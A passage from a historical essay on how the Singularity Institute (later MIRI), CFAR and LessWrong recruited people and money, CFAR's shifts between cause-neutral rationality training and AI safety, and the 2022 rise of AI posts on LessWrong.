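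In the replies, one reader said that a single bad argument in Yudkowsky's answer to Karnofsky had lowered their opinion of the institute. Another was much more inclined to support it after reading Muehlhauser's answer. A third had been annoyed by the institute's earlier silence and was encouraged by the new explanations. This reader warned, however, that comments were a poor guide to donations, because people tend to write about whatever still bothers them.

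Someone else pointed out that the institute could probably raise more money by manipulating donors, but that would exploit the weaknesses in reasoning that LessWrong was meant to correct. A charity that only wanted money could have sent its supporters good news and avoided arguments. The institute instead appealed for donations on the same site where its critics posted. Karnofsky's advice not to donate appeared there a few months before the winter 2012 drive, which still reached its target.

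### The visiting fellows

Salamon's post *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, published during the moratorium, carried a note saying it was "specially exempted" from the ban because it was urgent. The institute evidently thought the rule would otherwise have applied, and no other organisation could have excused itself from LessWrong's rules in this way.

About fifteen people spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects to reduce existential risk. Salamon called them "15 Less Wrongers" when she invited more people to apply. The site had been open for only about four months when they arrived, so they cannot have spent long learning to reason there. Many of them had probably been reading Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias or his old mailing list.

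*Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) announced a programme that people could join at any time of year, replacing the summer project. Salamon wrote of the summer group that "it felt like I was learning to think". Visiting fellows would get a room, food and, if they needed it, air fare, but no other payment. She asked for people who could get things done, seriously aspired to be rational, and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Experience in management, writing, law or web design would help, as would a talent for mathematics or philosophy. She also wanted people who differed from the typical LessWrong user. Applicants only had to send a short email.

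Salamon worried that good people would be too modest to apply, which she said had already happened more than once. She told them to let the institute be the one to say no. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote. Although anyone who believed her would have felt a moral duty to send an email, the advice was sensible, because an application takes little time to read and the charity might otherwise lose a good researcher to shyness.

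Some of the work was for LessWrong itself. Salamon's sample projects included improving the site's wiki and writing good posts for it, alongside research on decision theory and academic papers about AI risk. A reader could become a fellow and write posts about reasoning that would attract other readers. Such posts helped with recruiting and also gave people who had no interest in the institute something to read.

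One reader asked why the institute, if it wanted to build a Friendly AI, recruited from a "predominantly amateur talent pool" like LessWrong and not from Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky replied that those companies were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads and other "superstars", young or experienced, with as much variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group.

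His answer suggests that he did not expect to recruit the core research team from ordinary LessWrong readers. The fellows could help with papers, websites and publicity, and a few might turn out to be good enough for the core team. The institute also looked beyond the site for fellows. Within a day or so, a supporter forwarded Salamon's call to SL4, Yudkowsky's old mailing list, whose members already knew the subject.

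By the summer of 2010 the terms had become more flexible. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) offered stays of between a week and three months. It was addressed both to people who had been interested in the institute for a while but had not yet got in touch and to people who were "just looking for a good way to spend a week or more" of their summer. In the comments, a newcomer asked how the institute planned to stop an AI apocalypse, or whether that was "one of those things they haven't figured out yet". The institute had not figured it out, and was looking for researchers for that reason.

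Murray told Karnofsky that the programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, which was more than a third of the $500,000 he estimated the institute spent each year. By comparison, the institute paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and Salamon $36,000. Murray added that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". If he was right, visitors and others who gave because of the programme had donated nearly as much as it cost. At the early 2011 rate, a year of such donations would have exceeded what ordinary donors gave in the winter challenge.

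Hosting fellows is a very good way for a charity to recruit. It can watch possible employees at work for weeks, and some of those it doesn't hire may become supporters. The practice also fits the worry that social ties helped persuade people, since someone who has lived with the staff for a month will find it harder to turn down a request for money. An outsider can't easily tell whether social ties or arguments persuaded a fellow, because the same month also gives the fellow time to ask every question they have about AI.

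At least one visiting fellow moved into a longer position. Peter de Blanc was a visiting fellow in 2009, when he wrote a paper on a technical problem in the theory of ideal AI. By February 2011 he was a research fellow preparing work for a conference on general AI, and received a room, food and $1,500 a month. The institute seems never to have published how many of its fellows or staff first came to it as LessWrong readers. Most of the senior people in early 2011 had not come that way, since Yudkowsky had founded the institute, and Salamon and Michael Vassar were already involved when the site opened.

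### From atheist blogger to executive director

Luke Muehlhauser is the clearest case of a reader who became important to the institute. Another user teased him that the name of his blog about religion and philosophy, Common Sense Atheism, was starting to seem wrong because he now wrote mostly about intelligent machines.

Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that he had almost completely lost interest in the philosophy of religion, and that working on anything except Friendly AI "seems kinda pointless to me now". But he was not rich and could not keep studying it unpaid for long. Another user again suggested that he try the visiting fellows programme, saying it would cover his living costs and, in his case, probably lead to a permanent research job.

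He arrived as an intern in April 2011 and soon began working with Salamon on web pages to introduce the institute's ideas. He was executive director by November.

This is very close to what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2009. He thought the New Atheism was already moving towards rationality, and that some people who cared about clear thinking would join the AI project. Muehlhauser did, and brought many of his readers to LessWrong. The site also let him show what he could do before the institute paid him.

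It is less clear that he needed LessWrong to teach him to reason before he could be convinced about AI risk. He had been writing about arguments and evidence for years, and a good academic paper on the subject might have convinced him just as well. He also became a director who changed the institute's plans rather than loyally following them, and wanted to move it away from movement-building and towards research.

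### The institute without the site

Contributions rose by 76 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while LessWrong was well known and active. Over the same years the institute gained Tallinn as a donor, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story found a large audience, and Muehlhauser introduced proper bookkeeping and a working donor database. Any of these could have increased the institute's income. Some of them depended on LessWrong, because Muehlhauser had come through the site and many readers moved between it and the story.

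The institute announced its winter 2010 challenge on its own blog on 21 December, and the LessWrong post followed on the 26th. A daily record of gifts would show whether donations jumped after the LessWrong post, but they might have jumped without it. The five days before the post included Christmas, and the five days after it were the last chance for Americans to claim a tax deduction for that year. The institute could have learned more by asking every donor how they had first heard of it and whether they would have given without the LessWrong post.

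The site's effect on staff is harder to estimate, because one person can matter so much. If LessWrong had not existed, Thiel would probably still have given, since he had done so for years. Some of the fellows would have come through SL4 or the Summit. Yudkowsky would also have had several more years for research, and the institute might have published papers that attracted the mathematicians he wanted. But he had tried to find people without a rationality site from 2000 to 2006 and was unhappy with how few he got. Muehlhauser might have heard about Friendly AI from someone else in 2011, or he might have gone on writing about religion.

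## How the rationality and AI work were separated, and how AI later came to fill the site

In 2011 the institute ran a short rationality "minicamp" and a summer-long "boot camp", and these grew into CFAR. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* gives 2012 as the founding year and lists Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders.

The institute also gave up most of its other work for the general public. Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology, took over the Singularity Summit at the end of 2012. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI. It then concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI and invited outside mathematicians to research workshops.

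CFAR was free to ignore AI. At times it taught anyone who wanted to learn, which would suit founders who cared about rationality for its own sake. At other times it chose its students with AI in mind, which would be tempting if the founders mainly wanted recruits for the AI work.

### A neutral charity with close ties to MIRI

Galef and Smith joined CFAR intending to make it "cause-neutral", teaching people to think without favouring any cause. Salamon, who had recruited for the institute since 2009, later said she had "goofed this up" with them. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, from December 2016, she blamed poor planning and compared her mistake to promising a friend to finish a project by Tuesday and then not doing it. So CFAR's own founders also disagreed over whether rationality was the purpose or the means.

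CFAR wasn't very separate from MIRI either, since they shared staff and office space. One person who enjoyed CFAR's May 2016 workshop but was "super skeptical" of much of MIRI's work said they had been willing to go partly because the two organizations were separate, "or at least" pretended to be.

CFAR also worked for MIRI directly. In July 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a remark that the programme was "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". It also lists a recommended grant of $111,757 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students. But in 2016 CFAR received a larger grant, $304,000 over two years, for a summer programme on applied rationality and cognition. CFAR was running both AI and rationality programmes before it announced any change of purpose.

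### CFAR's turn to AI safety

Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, posted on 3 December 2016, that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety and that poor collective reasoning was holding the field back more than a shortage of supporters was. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, mainly among the fairly small groups working on existential risk. The groups she named were AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking happens.

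Salamon ruled out teaching these people CFAR's own opinions about AI, arguing that creating a safe AI was a research problem and that nobody yet had opinions worth copying. She called the alternative "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how accurate someone's probabilities are. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

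Jonah Sinick, who had criticised the institute's public relations in 2010, pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would mean making people less accurate. He also showed that the score handles rare events badly. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1 per cent chance and another gave it one in a million, the first scores about 0.98 and the second almost exactly 1, so the second receives hardly any extra penalty for a far worse mistake. That is a serious flaw for people who worry about unlikely catastrophes. Sinick suggested using the logarithmic score instead, which penalises the second forecaster much more heavily.

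In the comments on the announcement, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, one reader asked whether CFAR was admitting that it could help only with AI safety. Another suggested that "this was their endgame all along", now that CFAR had built a base of people who liked it.

Salamon had added a clarification that first called CFAR's aim "explicitly AI Safety" and then promised continued support for the art of rationality and for people who loved it. One commenter said they would be much happier if CFAR aimed at rationality in general, with AI safety as one of its projects, even if its activities looked almost the same. Salamon deleted the clarification. She said the general workshops would continue with "less direct focus", partly because CFAR valued an independent rationality community and partly because it needed the fees.

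The wording mattered to this commenter because people who come to a rationality class run by an AI safety organisation may suspect that it has an agenda, and because the staff may feel pressure to agree that AI is important without thinking it through. The commenter proposed having two organisations. CFAR would keep its name and old purpose, and a new group would work on reasoning about AI. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for a good independent rationality organisation.

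Another commenter imagined a way to compare the two. Two copies of CFAR start with the same team and share nothing for two years. One teaches rationality in general and the other works on AI safety. Each then writes a curriculum for the other. If the general CFAR wrote the better AI curriculum, specialising would have been a mistake even for someone who cared only about AI.

### Donors who objected

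The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps. In the discussion of Salamon's follow-up, he said he would probably stop his modest donations. He argued that if CFAR's staff taught people concerned about AI all day and then socialised with people who shared that concern, they would be tempted to find and promote only the methods of reasoning that supported it. They would also miss what people with other kinds of minds could teach them. He added that it would be hard to tell whether they were succeeding, because only a technical expert can judge progress on AI risk, whereas a layperson can look up the world's average temperature. CFAR proposed to train those experts itself.

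He had hoped in 2011 that learning to think clearly would produce rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would bring in more resources. Five years later, he thought it had helped awkward young engineers find friends and get perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more done, and he was "very disappointed".

Others thought he was ignoring CFAR's largest success. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for AI safety after a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk charity. Some of its founders, including Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, had attended CFAR workshops. This is a good example of rationality training helping the AI cause, but Tallinn is weak evidence for it because he had been matching donations to the Singularity Institute since 2010, before CFAR existed.

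Another commenter defended the new focus, arguing that it helped people coordinate. If everyone in a group knows the others are committed to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on one another, which is harder in an organisation that calls itself neutral. But the change also put off another donor, who had held back in earlier years partly because CFAR seemed to favour certain causes, and who would now give it nothing. This donor promised to fund a properly neutral organisation more generously than CFAR if someone started one.

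Several people who considered AI safety extremely important wanted CFAR to stay neutral for that reason, because an explicit focus on AI might scare off useful participants. One reader described how CFAR had drawn people to the San Francisco Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", meaning existential risk. The reader approved of CFAR serving as a gateway, which critics had held against it. Announcing its aim made CFAR less useful as a gateway, and anyone who now signed up could know what the organisation wanted.

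### Whether AI researchers needed the training

Some commenters doubted that people who knew a lot about AI were likely to lack rationality. Someone replied with a story from Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take. Kahneman once led a team writing a textbook on judgement, and everyone guessed that they would finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, and the expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

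The story shows that experts can fail to use what they know, but it also raises doubts about rationality training. If Kahneman couldn't avoid the mistake while writing a textbook about it, a few days at a workshop might not help much. One sceptic added that if CFAR could reliably train people out of the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune from software companies.

The defender of the training also suggested that AI researchers may dismiss the danger because admitting it would mean their work was dangerous. The sceptic answered that safety researchers have a similar reason to exaggerate the danger, because without it they would be working on a non-problem. Both suspicions are reasonable, so training that made people better at noticing convenient beliefs should have made some AI safety researchers question their views too. A CFAR that existed to serve AI safety would have had less reason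 to welcome that result than a neutral CFAR would.

Salamon disliked having to choose between the two purposes. When Zolayvar (2016) invited people to discuss the change, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon asked for a "wrong question" button. She wanted CFAR to pursue rationality "for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted she hadn't found a clear way to say this.

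This is close to Yudkowsky's idea in 2009 that anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done with a pure heart, and it makes some sense. A government can fund pure mathematics because some of it will turn out to be useful for codes, and this works as long as the mathematicians can follow their curiosity and choose their own problems. CFAR kept some of this freedom, since Salamon promised exploratory workshops that didn't start from AI, but the AI cause now influenced whom it taught.

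### A hiring ground, then a fresh start

Most of CFAR's programmes between 2015 and 2018 were not designed to find staff for MIRI, though its instructors looked out for promising people. From about 2018, CFAR recruited more actively for MIRI. Its staff had started AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops much like its ordinary ones, and used it to look for people who might work on MIRI's projects. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers. When someone estimated in 2021 that CFAR was about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI, Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. By then the pandemic had stopped most of CFAR's public work, and MIRI had ended the research programmes it had been hiring for.

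CFAR's funders may have encouraged this. According to the EA Forum's page, by June 2022 it had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that split off from GiveWell, and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016, the year CFAR changed its purpose, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. But the foundation also paid for general training, including the 2016 summer programme, so CFAR's staff could have chosen to continue some of it.

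In 2025, CFAR announced two pilot workshops after "about five years of hibernation". CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program* describes the first as its first mainline workshop since 2022. CFAR also asked people to call it *A* Center for Applied Rationality, because it no longer wanted to appear to be trying to be the one central place for the subject. On its home page, it welcomed visitors' own schools of thought and any "beefs with 'the rationalists'". It counted 1,317 workshop alumni.

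The workshop that CFAR scheduled for September 2026 combined new material with classes from the old curriculum, including one on trigger-action plans, in which people decide in advance how they will respond to a particular event. CFAR advertised the workshop as applied rationality, with no requirement that participants work on AI.

CFAR's return to general workshops is some of the better evidence that Salamon and her colleagues cared about rationality for its own sake. AI safety had far more money and attention in 2025 than in 2016, so an organisation that wanted only to recruit for it would have had good reason to run AI workshops. CFAR ran general ones instead and missed its fundraising goal, though it had received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor earlier that year. Still, Salamon was again in charge, and general workshops can also find people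 for AI work, as CFAR's earlier ones had.

### The decline and relaunch of LessWrong

LessWrong had declined while CFAR grew. Yudkowsky stopped posting there and wrote on Facebook instead, and Scott Alexander moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which became much more popular than LessWrong. In late November 2016, a week before she announced CFAR's new focus, Salamon published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She argued that the community still produced good writing but no longer had one place where people could count on others to read it and respond.

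Her main reason for wanting such a place was humanity's survival. She wrote that the world was in "a deadly puzzle" and that people needed to think together about technical problems in AI safety, everything surrounding those problems, and ways of thinking. In 2009, she had liked the idea of putting AI on a sister site so that LessWrong could remain a separate rationalist community, but now she wanted AI safety and rationality to be discussed together.

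The commenters blamed many things for the decline. One thought that LessWrong's habit of avoiding politics had driven Alexander away. Another replied that the comments on Slate Star Codex showed why the site should keep avoiding politics. Some complained about newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy but hadn't read the Sequences, while others complained that regulars told people to read the Sequences even when the essays didn't answer the objection. The site also had practical problems, including old code that few people understood and a name that many associated with the Roko affair.

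Several said nobody seemed to be in charge. Salamon proposed making a moderator called Vaniver "BDFL", short for "benevolent dictator for life", a title that some software projects give their leaders. She offered to arrange it with Yudkowsky, MIRI and Trike Apps, the company that had registered the domain. So MIRI still had a say over LessWrong four years after the training had moved out, but had evidently made little use of it. That fits the suspicion that the institute would lose interest in the forum once it had other ways to find people and money, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Yudkowsky had tired of running a forum and nobody had replaced him.

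A new team led by Oliver Habryka opened a rebuilt version of the site in September 2017. The next year the team launched the Alignment Forum for research on making AI systems do what people want. Every post there also appears on LessWrong, but only approved members can post to the Alignment Forum directly.

### The surge of AI posts in 2022

In 2021 AI was still one large subject among several on the new site, none of which made up more than 30 per cent of posts. Raymond Arnold, a member of the team, reported in October 2022 that AI posts had risen sharply around April of that year, while posts on rationality and most other subjects had stayed about level. He wrote in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that the front page was almost entirely about AI much of the time.

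AI's share of a site's posts can grow without anyone losing interest in rationality. Suppose a site gets 50 posts a month about AI and 150 about other things. If the AI posts triple and the rest stay the same, AI's share rises from 25 to 50 per cent. One reader who analysed six months of posts in 2022 found that only about 25 per cent were related to AI, which is hard to reconcile with Arnold's description. The reader may have used a narrower definition of AI-related, or AI posts may have attracted more votes and so filled more of the front page.

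Arnold suggested several causes. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had published a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", arguing that humanity would probably not survive advanced AI, and he followed it with a long list of reasons. Around the same time, Google introduced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. New programmes were also training people to do AI safety research, and their students wrote about their work. Yudkowsky's posts helped AI crowd out everything else on the site, which he had feared would happen when he banned the subject in 2009.

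Arnold thought the surge might be fine, since AI might be the most important problem in the world, but he had two worries. LessWrong had benefited from people thinking about many different things, and newcomers who saw only AI might leave without contributing what they knew about other subjects. He also believed rationality was what the community had to offer AI research. Much public discussion of AI was confused, and some of the questions were philosophical or political ones that people find hard to think about clearly.

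### Promoting rationality to the readers

The team tried to show readers more writing about rationality without relying on new posts. It published CFAR's handbook as a series. The complete Sequences had about 400 posts, so the team also made a selection that a newcomer could read in a weekend. The front page began to feature older series of essays, and the site's archive recommendations now covered only rationality and "world modeling", LessWrong's label for posts about how parts of the world work. The team also rewrote the About page to explain why the site had so much about AI.

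In January 2023 LessWrong changed the default filters so that new posts on rationality and world modelling would rank higher. The filters add points to a post's karma, or subtract them, before the site sorts the list. If the bonus is 10 points, a rationality post with 30 karma ranks level with an AI post of the same age that has 40. Readers could already set their own bonuses and penalties or hide a subject, but several people in Arnold's thread had never noticed these options.

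Arnold was wary of just asking for more rationality posts. He thought the best ones came from people who had achieved something difficult and could describe how they thought while doing it. In this community, those people were increasingly working on AI, so the site was losing some of the writers it most needed on rationality. He didn't want to fill the gap with untested advice from college students.

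Readers' replies varied. One who had been on the site since the beginning came almost entirely for the AI posts, and another found everything else a distraction from work. One reader said there were too many AI posts to read, so they read almost none and visited less. Another had given AI the maximum penalty, then hidden it, but kept finding unlabelled AI posts. A reader who followed the site by RSS feed thought the site was now for discussing AI alignment, with rationality "as an afterthought".

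Some readers found the AI posts distressing. One, who lived in a rural area and had no technical training, wrote that the posts caused them severe anxiety and that they had considered blocking the site, though they liked most of the rest. When someone suggested that they could probably contribute to the field, they answered that this would mean risking their family's livelihood to be anxious all the time. Yudkowsky had worried in 2009 that talk of AI would sap people's enthusiasm for smaller tasks, but this reader was close to giving up the lessons on reasoning altogether.

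Commenters again proposed dividing the site, but this time an alignment researcher suggested a sub-forum for rationality rather than for AI. Arnold preferred to keep the two together. He said one way to study rationality is to ask how to build a perfectly rational mind from scratch, so AI had always been one of the reasons for the site's other interests.

### An old agenda or a larger subject

The surge could be read as a late victory for the institute's original agenda. LessWrong's founder helped start it, and Arnold defended rationality partly by saying that AI researchers needed it. One long-standing user wrote in Arnold's thread that Yudkowsky had meant the Sequences both as a foundation for the community and as "part of a training funnel to produce alignment researchers".

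But the people running LessWrong adjusted the site to promote topics other than AI, which they would hardly have done if they had been waiting for AI to take over. Much of the growth in AI posts also came from outside. A commenter who had been to several effective altruism conferences in early 2022 reported that people there were sending anyone interested in AI safety to LessWrong. Others posted to get noticed and find a job. One undergraduate, who had posted once in the previous four years, wrote about AI safety six times in six months after getting funding and an internship. The student attributed the change to the new careers and said that recent progress in AI had hardly changed their views.

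Interest in AI risk had been spreading beyond LessWrong for years. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in the mid-2010s Musk and Stephen Hawking drew attention to the risks, thousands of people signed an open letter, and Musk and Sam Altman backed the founding of OpenAI. The surge on LessWrong still began before most of the public was paying attention, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. LessWrong's readers reacted early because many of them already knew the arguments, and some of the money and jobs that drew in new writers existed because people from the same community had asked for them for years. It is therefore hard to separate the growth of the subject from the institute's earlier efforts.

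The surge did change how people reached the AI work. Yudkowsky had believed that people needed to learn to reason before they could see the case for it. The user who described the funnel thought that it had succeeded and that any AI safety researcher who didn't know the Sequences would be a "unicorn". Another commenter was trying to reduce the risks from AI but hadn't read most of the Sequences. This commenter was also steering talented friends towards the same work and found that some of them didn't like rationalist writing at all.
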